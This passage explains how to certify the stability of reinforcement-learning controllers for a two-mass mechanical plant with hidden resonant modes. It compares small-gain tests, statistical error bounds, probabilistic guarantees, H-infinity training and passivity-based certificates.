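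Measuring the model error is hard because the error can be concentrated in a very narrow band of frequencies. Suppose an engineer shakes the two-mass plant at 1, 3, 5 radians per second and so on, and multiplies each measured error by T. With the sensor on B, the largest product is 0.74, at 11 radians per second, so the loop seems to pass the small-gain test. But the product reaches 7 at 10 radians per second, between the readings at 9 and 11. Lighter damping makes a mode both more dangerous and easier to miss.

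*Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2025) obtains a bound on the model's error from recorded runs, at a chosen level of risk. It scores how badly the model fits each run and takes a high percentile of the scores as the bound. By its formula, a finite bound requires at least 19 runs at a risk of 5 per cent and at least 99 at 1 per cent. The result limits the average tracking error.

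The statistics also require that the recorded runs be *exchangeable* with runs under a reference controller, meaning roughly that both come from the same conditions. The trained policy must also track better than that reference. This is hard to meet when a mode is hidden, because gentle recorded runs may barely excite the mode, and a faster policy can then cause a much larger error than any in the recordings.

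Other researchers try to do without an explicit bound. *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves stability from a limited number of trials, with a probability that approaches certainty as the trials become longer and more numerous. Trials on the real machine would automatically include its hidden modes. However, the published demonstration used a simulated cart and pole, and trials on hardware would mean running a policy not yet known to be safe.

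*H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper from the same group, treats modelling error and outside disturbances as a single signal of limited size and trains a second network to choose the worst such signal. The simulated cart and pole then withstood blows of four to six times the largest control force, as well as large changes in the pole's length and the cart's mass. None of these tests added a state, and with a hidden pendulum, assuming a limit on the signal would be circular in the same way as for adaptive controllers.

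A stability certificate covers only model errors inside its assumed bound. Someone therefore has to measure how large the error is, unless the system uses the matching pair of force actuator and velocity sensor described earlier. With such a pair, the structure can return only energy that the motor has put into it or that it held at the start. Engineers call such a plant *passive*. The policy u = −2y − 2.83y′ is also passive, apart from its sign, and connecting the two gives a stable loop for any number of extra masses and damped springs, whatever their frequencies.

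This passivity certificate requires no limit on the size of the error, and it succeeds where the small-gain test failed. In dissipativity terms, its supply rate is the product of force and velocity. The designer still has to know that the actuator and sensor are a matching pair. Delay can undo the guarantee, so the designer also has to measure the lag of the motor, sensor and computer, and check that it is small up to the highest frequency at which a mode could matter.
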